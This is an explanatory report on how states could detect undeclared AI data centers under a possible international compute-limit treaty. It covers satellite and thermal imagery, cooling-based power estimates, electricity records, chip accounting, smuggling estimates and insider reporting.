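# Detecting undeclared or hidden AI data centers with national technical means

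## What is a hidden AI data center, and why would states search for one?

A data center is a building, or part of a building, that houses computer systems. Companies train and run large AI models in data centers with thousands of specialized processors, or AI chips. The usual unit for comparing these sites is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If states ever agree to limit AI development, they will probably define the limits in terms of AI chips and require each party to declare where it keeps them. An undeclared data center holds chips covered by the agreement, but its owner has not reported it. A hidden data center is an undeclared one that its owner actively tries to conceal.

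The parties to an agreement can monitor only the chips they know about. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check the operator's logs at a declared site, but not at a site they have never heard of. A state could follow every rule at its declared sites and still train a forbidden model at a secret one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list secret projects on undeclared chips among the treaty's significant difficulties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

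### National technical means

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem around 1970, when they wanted to limit each other's missiles but neither would allow the other's inspectors into its bases. They settled for what each could observe from outside, mainly by satellite. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 called these tools "national technical means of verification". To make them reliable enough to depend on, it barred each party from interfering with the other's means or using deliberate concealment to defeat them. Later treaties contain similar language, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and New START in 2010.

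Scher and colleagues apply both duties to AI. Their definition of national technical means covers satellite, aerial, cyber and signals capabilities, thermal imaging and other remote sensing. A broader sense of the term, which suits the search for data centers better, also includes human sources, financial records and anything else a national intelligence service can gather with little or no access granted by the other side.

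Where the duty not to conceal applies, building a roof to mask waste heat from the other side's satellites is a breach, regardless of what the chips underneath are used for. An accuser still has to detect the roof, but then has to prove only the concealment, which is easier than proving a training run.

National means can also supply the grounds for an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence from member states. The MIRI draft similarly lets a party with "credible information" request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, which the host must allow within 24 hours. But the request needs consensus in an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either government could veto a visit to its own territory. The requesting state would then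 have only the information it had gathered itself.

### Finding a site and knowing what it does

An undeclared site is not necessarily hidden. The draft requires parties to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and gives them 120 days to do it. A university laboratory could own such a cluster and miss the deadline through carelessness. Its government could find the cluster from sales records, without satellites.

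Hidden sites are harder to find, and hardest when the government owns them, because domestic authorities will not look for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of verification methods, gives the extreme case of an underwater data center with strong operational security, which would be hard to find with the search methods the survey describes.

Finding a site is also a different task from determining what its chips are doing, and MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research treats them as separate goals. Most AI chips can both train a model and run a finished one (inference), and an agreement may forbid training while allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the report on which that summary is based, that an operator might make training look like inference by running it 20% slower.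 The stronger checks they describe, such as re-running a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, need the operator's cooperation.

National technical means therefore help mostly with the first task. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly says that they can detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports or payments, but are weak against software violations and concerted efforts to hide.

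### The methods, and what their ratings mean

Scher and Thiergart list ways intelligence services could look for undeclared sites, some of which target the building. Satellite photographs can show a data center or its power supply under construction, but a data center can resemble other industrial buildings, and the photographs are unlikely to reveal whether it contains AI chips. Infrared satellites record heat, and a working data center may stand out because its chips and cooling run continuously and its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. Geophysical sensing can detect underground digging, but it may not distinguish a data center from any other bunker. Analysts can also look for unexplained electricity demand on the grid and from off-grid generators.

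Governments could also monitor communications, money and people. Signals and cyber intelligence would target AI developers, chip producers and data centers. Financial intelligence would trace purchases of chips, raw materials and data center components, since a covert AI project is expensive and may leave a substantial trail. Human intelligence could come from spies, careless talk, whistleblowers and formal interviews. Governments could also track personnel, since by the report's estimate only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development or to the design and manufacture of its chips. A government could try to confirm that these people are not working on something secret.

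Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of visual satellites, infrared satellites, human sources, financial intelligence and personnel tracking as "High", and estimate that each would take less than a year to design and put in place. These ratings describe the obstacles to implementing a method, not how well it detects data centers. Their appendix on feasibility estimates defines "High" as meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably deliver in a year. "Low" means that a method is a very difficult technical project or is politically intractable.

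All of this assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

"High" for infrared satellites means roughly that states know how to use them for this purpose and could begin within a year. The rating does not measure the chance of finding any particular site, so the report can rate the methods highly and still advise governments to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward.

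### Chips, megawatts and days

The size at which a site becomes a concern depends on how much power its chips draw, which affects how visible the site is, and on how quickly they could finish a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW) and 5,000 draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. That is a little over one kilowatt per chip, so 10 MW runs roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would run slightly fewer actual H100s, but newer chips do more computing per watt. If efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year, the rate their report cites, the computing power of those 5,000 H100s would need less than 2.5 MW after two years.

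The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work. Real training runs fall short of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they manage 40%. Then 5,000 H100s perform

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations per second,

and a run of 10^24 operations takes

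10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^18) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

The 10^24 figure comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit any training run above it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Models that already existed when the agreement began could receive at most 10^23 operations of further training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which the 5,000 chips could match in 17 days. A site with that many chips, using as much electricity as a small town, could therefore exceed the 10^24 limit in under a week.

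The same arithmetic for other sizes, at 40% utilization:

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^22 operations (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 operations (prohibition begins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

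Scher and colleagues get shorter times for 16 chips, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. With these assumptions, 5,000 chips would reach 10^24 in 2.3 days. The difference, a factor of two and a half, doesn't affect the argument.

The draft sets its declaration limit at 16 chips partly because, as the row for 16 chips shows, someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitored range in one to three weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited one. Chips are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues stopped at 16 partly because lower limits would be less and less feasible, and they expect even this one to be challenging. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite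 difficult below 100. Under their draft, states would therefore have to account for clusters several hundred times smaller than the ones a foreign government could confidently find, and domestic authorities working alongside international inspectors would cover most of that gap. Negotiators have sometimes gone further in limiting rules to what can be detected. The 1963 test ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

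The size of data center that matters is also shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train would take about 1,000 two years later. Distributed training, which splits the training of one model across several sites, also makes each site smaller. A state that wanted to use 100,000 chips could spread them over twenty sites of 5,000, and an outside observer would then be looking for twenty 6 MW sites instead of one 130 MW site.

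### Who would be searching

Parties to an agreement would have the most obvious reason to search for hidden data centers, and China might be checking the United States rather than the reverse. In one hypothetical future that Scher and Thiergart sketch, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China does most of the verifying. Parties would also want to watch countries outside the agreement, where inspectors have no right of entry.

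Some governments would need to be able to find hidden data centers even without a treaty. Proponents of deterrence between AI powers want each state to threaten to disable a rival's project before it produces a decisive advantage. That threat is weak if nobody can locate the rival's data center. Scher and colleagues argue that their draft agreement would strengthen deterrence, because once chips sit in a few known places, other states can watch them and disable them if necessary.

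The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but the terms they have announced do not address monitoring. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two steps. Neither account mentions a limit on computing power or a way to check compliance with one.

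Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise would be hard to verify by satellite in any case, because imagery can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

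Until a limit on chips between states takes effect, no data center is undeclared in the strict sense, and no AI agreement forbids a government from hiding one. A state that wants to know where its rival's AI chips are must rely on ordinary intelligence work, and the owner of the chips is free to hide them.

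## What can satellites see, and how small a site can they find?

The best public evidence on detecting AI data centers from above comes from people who map sites that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the non-profit research institute recognizes and measures the sites in its open database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains in more detail how to read the images. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two accounts are not independent.

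### From cleared land to cooling fans

Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel, enough to notice cleared land and large new buildings. An analyst needs about 50 centimeters per pixel to recognize electrical equipment and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit, and commercial companies sell images that sharp.

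Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and much of the work happens in the open. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add a roof and walls. Substations and cooling equipment come near the end. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can be useful years later, because the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold, which photographs from above can't show once the roof is in place.

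At the shell stage, the building could still be a warehouse, and it probably is one if trucks and loading bays line its edges. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for a combination of substation, backup generators and cooling equipment. The substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China or the Gulf it may be inside a building. The backup generators, usually diesel, look like a row of narrow rectangles beside the hall and have no visible fans. The cooling equipment has fans, and the chips produce so much heat that it extends around the building or onto the roof. Cooling towers, which evaporate water to remove heat, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones.

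### Turning fans into megawatts

Analysts can also use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said that the team often has little direct information about a site's power, and that a power estimate can be used to estimate the site's computing power and cost.

Epoch AI built its model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The analyst enters the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, and the model returns the amount of heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

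IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's maximum power divided by the computers' maximum power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

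At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

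Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers in this building could therefore draw about 175 to 210 MW.

Most estimates will be rougher. The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how fast the operator runs its fans, which a photograph doesn't show. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity can be twice the figure from Epoch AI's model or half of it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the team learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere it gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But the team had tuned the model on this reference data, so the comparison is a weak test. The team's further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

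Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model also doesn't cover standard Amazon Web Services buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

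Estimating a site's chips from its power usually requires knowing who owns the site. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. An analyst who found a site with no known owner would have to guess which chips it held, and 10 MW of new chips can do far more computing than 10 MW of old ones.

### How much Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's share at 44%, across 86 sites, by September 16, 2026. The latest estimate, for December 3, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW.

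The remaining 54% is unmapped but not necessarily hidden. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, focuses on the largest sites, and started with the United States. It misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could have a lot of computing power.

To find the 46%, the team started with news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases, then used satellite images to confirm and measure the sites. For example, it learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, the researchers scanned images of the area, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Permits also help, because American companies normally need them to install diesel generators, which pollute the air. A government would not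 publish permits or announcements for a secret site.

Researchers can also measure sites in less open countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. That is still nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger doesn't show how small a site an outsider could find.

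### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add when the analyst already knows the location. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed soil, which supports the claim. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel visible from above was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

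An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, is more relevant to the search for undeclared sites. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that identifies the site as a future data center.

The second case is Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation serving the site. A second substation looked about the same size, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plans. The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

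xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A foreign government can refuse to allow the kind of flight that revealed this breach.

Despite these cases, a report by the Federation of American Scientists calls satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large hall can look generic and a smaller one may occupy an existing building.

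### How small a site stands out

Researchers have tried to automate the search for at least a decade. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (2016), Buskirk trained software on 79 Landsat scenes. The most relevant test for AI agreements used Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program designed to tell data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the classifier found every data center above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

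Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. A 6 MW site, which falls in that range, is big enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit within a week.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the sample, which affects how much a perfect score means. A program that misses one site in four would have about a 6% chance of finding ten out of ten, but almost no chance of finding a hundred out of a hundred. They also don't give a false alarm rate. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish a lower limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

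Their own contribution is an explanation of why small sites disappear. They compare the cooling that a site needs at each size with the cooling on ordinary American commercial buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
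| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like ordinary packaged air conditioners | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a large array of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with nothing distinctive outside.

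The amount of cooling relative to building size explains more of the difference between 10 MW and 1 MW sites than the percentages do, since the relevant equipment appears on 3% of buildings in both cases. An ordinary commercial building needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter, so one of 2,000 square meters needs about 0.2 MW, and 10 MW would be fifty times what it needs. But 1 MW is normal for a hospital or office block of 10,000 square meters. A small AI cluster inside such a building might add only a chiller or two to a roof that already has several.

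The type of cooling is also a less reliable guide than the table suggests. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers, which an analyst would recognize by how many there are. The Amazon buildings without visible fans probably draw well over 10 MW each. Epoch AI could identify some of them in Mississippi because Amazon had built the same design elsewhere. It expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. For now, a site well above 10 MW can lack the feature that analysts rely on most, even when nobody has tried to hide the site.

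### What heat adds

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat. For a 10 MW site of 2,000 square meters, that comes to

10,000,000 W ÷ 2,000 m² = 5,000 W/m²,

about five times the power of direct midday sunlight. If the roof had to radiate all of this itself, it would reach about 280°C. Real roofs stay far cooler because fans blow most of the heat away as warm air, or cooling towers carry it off as moist air. A thermal infrared camera measures the temperature of surfaces, so it mainly picks up the equipment that the heat passes through on its way out.

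How small a site a thermal satellite can find depends largely on its resolution. The American Landsat satellites record surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities. One pixel covers 10,000 square meters, five times the area of the 10 MW building. If the building were 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would appear about 2°C warmer, and a sunlit parking lot could have the same effect. The British company SatVu offers images at 3.5 meters per pixel. Each pixel covers about 12 square meters, so the building would fill about 160 of them, and an analyst could pick out larger pieces of cooling equipment.

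Data centers seem to warm the land around them. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The data heat island effect* using satellite records of land temperature, and Fortune (2026) reported an average increase of about 2°C across more than 6,000 sites. But the researchers already knew where the sites were, and an average over thousands of sites can be clear even if hardly any single site stands out. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt also warms the ground, whatever is inside the building.

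Thermal images are better at showing whether a known site is running. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Differences in heat across its rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts were active and which were dormant. SatVu described the activity as near-real-time, but the image must date from 2023, because the company's first satellite operated only from June to December of that year, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*, and its second did not launch until March 2026.

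The Rockdale image also shows the limits of the method. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train AI models, but a megawatt of mining produces as much heat as a megawatt of AI training. Without other information, an analyst could tell that the site was busy but not what it was for.

Governments and companies can now buy thermal images from SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image of a Cuban oil refinery taken two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. Thermal images can also correct an estimate based on photographs. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, used them to judge that a finished 50 MW building at the Vineland data center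 was not operating, even though its rooftop cooling was complete. An estimate based only on counting cooling fans would have included the building's 50 MW.

An analyst checking for the steady temperature that Scher and Thiergart describe needs images of the same building at several hours, including at night. SatVu's first satellite could take images by day and by night, but a state would need frequent passes over every candidate site. Cold stores and factories that run around the clock may also stay at a steady temperature.

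### A thousand innocent buildings

Even a very accurate program would produce a long list of wrong answers if a state used it to search a whole country. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the program screens a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms.

Suppose a program that searches satellite images finds all ten hidden AI data centers but also flags 1,000 other buildings by mistake. Analysts then have 1,010 buildings to check, of which about 1% are real targets. Thermal images might rule out nine-tenths of the false alarms, leaving 100. In practice they would probably rule out fewer, because the buildings most easily mistaken for data centers have a lot of cooling equipment and also run hot. Even a program that recognized data centers perfectly would flag every ordinary one that holds no AI chips.

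False positives are also a problem for people who map solar farms, which are easier targets because they look far more alike than data centers do. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps solar and wind farms worldwide, notes how much work it takes to filter out false positives. An earlier map of the world's solar installations required 550 terabytes of imagery and a million hours of processor time.

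Inspectors could settle the doubtful cases, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says satellite images are likely to be especially useful in combination with inspections. But few governments would open hundreds of ordinary factories to foreign inspectors because a program had flagged them. Searching a smaller area is easier because it produces fewer false alarms. At the same error rate, a county with 20,000 buildings would produce only 20, which one person could review. Epoch AI had this advantage in Mississippi because it knew which county to search before looking at the images.

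## What can power data, chip records and human sources add?

A satellite search gets much easier once other evidence points to a region, a company or a particular electricity customer. A state can look for that evidence in electricity records, in records of chips moving from factory to owner, and among people who know about the site.

### Electricity

A data center runs its chips day and night because idle chips waste money, so its power demand stays high and nearly flat. An office building draws most of its power during working hours. Engineers measure flatness with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A data center that peaks at 10 MW and averages 9.5 MW has a load factor of 0.95, while an office complex with the same peak and an average of 4 MW has a load factor of 0.4.

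This method needs readings that the utility holds. Koopmanschap and Barten think that relying on the utility's help limits the method against an adversary, since a government that is hiding a data center will not offer that help. A foreign state could instead steal the readings or place its own devices on the grid, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists both options.

Public statistics are too coarse to replace the utility's records. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to check whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of

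10^13 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,140 GW,

and a 10 MW site is less than one part in 100,000 of that. An analyst needs readings for single customers, or at least single substations.

Even with those readings, many other sites look the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. That is probably an undercount, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A 0.1 MW data center is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

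Grid data also has a gap that no amount of spying on the utility can close. If the owner generates power on site, the utility never sees the load. The fuel then becomes the evidence. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 10 MW site would need

10,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.25 liters = 60,000 liters a day,

or about two tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would attract less attention. The owner could also put the chips inside a power station. Coal plants normally use more than 5% of their output to run their own pumps, fans and mills, and 10 MW is only 1% of the output of a 1,000 MW plant. Off-grid power is a useful clue while it is unusual, but it will become a weaker one if ordinary data centers start to bring their own generators, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect American policy to encourage.

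### Counting the chips

Chip accounting starts from the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate how many exist and subtract those whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures for chips sold through 2025:

| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
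| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

They call these chips, but the unit must be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI gives about the same total in that unit.

Subtracting the identified companies' chips leaves 4.5 million unaccounted for. Without further tracing, that is the most a hidden cluster could contain. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million". They give no calculation for this lower figure.

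The data don't allow much precision here. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found on April 15, 2026, that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This inflated that category, and the world total, by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole estimated remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether their figures predate the correction. If they do, the 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million.

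A more basic problem is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database records which companies own chips but not where the chips are. This matters most when a government and its companies work together. Chinese analysts may know that Microsoft bought a batch of chips, but the purchase doesn't rule out that some went to a secret American site. The estimate of a million bounds hidden capacity only if every identified owner keeps its chips where it says it does.

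Even if the bound holds, it allows a great deal. A million H100-equivalents would draw around 1,000 MW, and a single site of that size would be hard to miss from above. The same chips could also fill 200 sites of 5,000, each big enough for a forbidden training run. To rule out even one such site, the accounts would have to be accurate to

5,000 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.025%.

The Oracle error alone was 200 times larger.

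The total has also grown since 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the world's stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error in counting it would amount to half a million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google uses, came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

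Accounting works much better for chips not yet made. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the final packaging. Inspectors at those few factories could track each new chip to a declared site, so states would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement. The governments that host the factories would have to consent. China's own production would require separate access, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

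### What smuggling reveals about the records

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have kept supplying them, which tests how well outsiders can track chips that someone wants to hide.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million for China probably excludes these chips, since it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for legal imports and domestic production alone. Adding the smuggled chips would bring China's total to about 1.8 million, or 2.7 million at the top of Epoch AI's interval.

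In one of its two methods for estimating how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI started from court cases and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the second, Bloomberg found that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI guesses that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion, which implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China lowers the estimate to about 530,000.

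The other approach uses the Chinese resale market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000 chips. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the sellers advertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

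The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on a guess about how much goes undetected. Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%. A secret government project would also be harder to detect than this market, because it would not need to advertise for customers or buy from sellers who advertise.

Public customs records can show that chips are missing, but not which building they went to. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but part of it could have an innocent cause, since countries often record goods differently when they pass through a third port.

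Individual shipping records trace chips closer to their destination but capture much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

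Checks by the seller can fail too. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

### People, messages and money

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These figures exclude the workers who build and maintain the data centers.

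A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing the project. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is 3% for 30 people, 25% for 287 and 71% for 1,254. The 0.1% is invented, and a government would try to lower it by vetting and watching its staff. It would also keep the group small, which AI is making easier as it takes over more of the research. Somebody would still have to install the chips and fix the cooling.

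Governments can try to make insiders more likely to come forward. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI paper, Scher (2026) puts whistleblowers first in an informal ranking of methods for finding covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests extending asylum offers to informants' families. But an engineer at a guarded site may have no safe way to contact a foreign government, whereas someone reporting fraud in New York can phone a lawyer. Regular face-to-face interviews would help, but the host country has to allow them.

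Intercepted messages can expose the people around a project more easily than the training itself. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the building. Downloads and software updates do cross the outside network, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that an owner can eliminate this weak signal by disconnecting the training computers. Buyers, shippers and managers still have to communicate. Encrypted texts have already exposed the smuggling of chips to China and Russia, as Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

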